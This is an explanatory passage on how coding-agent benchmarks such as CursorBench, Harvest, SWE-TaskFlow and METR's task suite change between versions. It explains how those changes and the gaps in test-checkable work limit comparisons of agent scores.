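A benchmark that follows current work has to change its tasks, so a new score may differ from an old one because the tasks are different. The top score on CursorBench 3.1 was 72.9%, but LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026) lists a top score of 60.4% for version 4.0 in November. A reader who compared the two numbers would wrongly conclude that agents had got worse.

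Changing even part of a task set can alter the measured trend. When METR (2026) expanded its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time for horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

Builders can connect two versions of a benchmark by running several models on both or by keeping some tasks from the old version. Jha and colleagues recommend the second approach for Harvest, but a Harvest task remains usable only while Meta can still cleanly undo the task's code change. The remaining tasks may come from parts of the codebase that change less often, which would bias the comparison between versions. Running older models on the new tasks avoids this bias, as long as providers still offer those models.

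SWE-TaskFlow fixes every user message in advance, which makes it easier to repeat but means the user never reacts to what the agent did. Some other benchmarks use a second language model to play the user, but then two agents may receive different messages on the same task.

### Work without a test

None of these methods fully covers work that tests can't check. Harvest leaves out test writing, vague requests and debugging over several messages, as well as documentation and interface changes. Its solve rates therefore apply only to the clearer, testable part of Meta's requests, and agents may do worse on the rest.

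SWE-TaskFlow adds questions about code, but the requirement for a script excludes any question whose answer can't be observed by running something. It can include a question about what a function does with an empty list, but not one about why the developers chose one design over another, which a new colleague might well want to know.

CursorBench covers more kinds of work because version 3.1 added code understanding, bug finding, planning and code review. However, outsiders can't inspect how Cursor grades a plan, so the benchmark with the widest coverage also has the scores that are hardest to check. SWE Atlas is a partial exception because it publishes question-answering, test-writing and refactoring tasks with written grading criteria.

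People can judge work that has no automatic test, as METR's staff did when they read evaluations that models had designed. According to Newsroom America, METR also had models score philosophical arguments and compared them with people, who did better. Such tasks get closer to planning and review than a hidden test can. But reading every answer takes expert time, and experts may disagree, as the two researchers at Meta did even about whether a test was relevant. A builder without enough expert time can still report what share of the target work the score leaves out.
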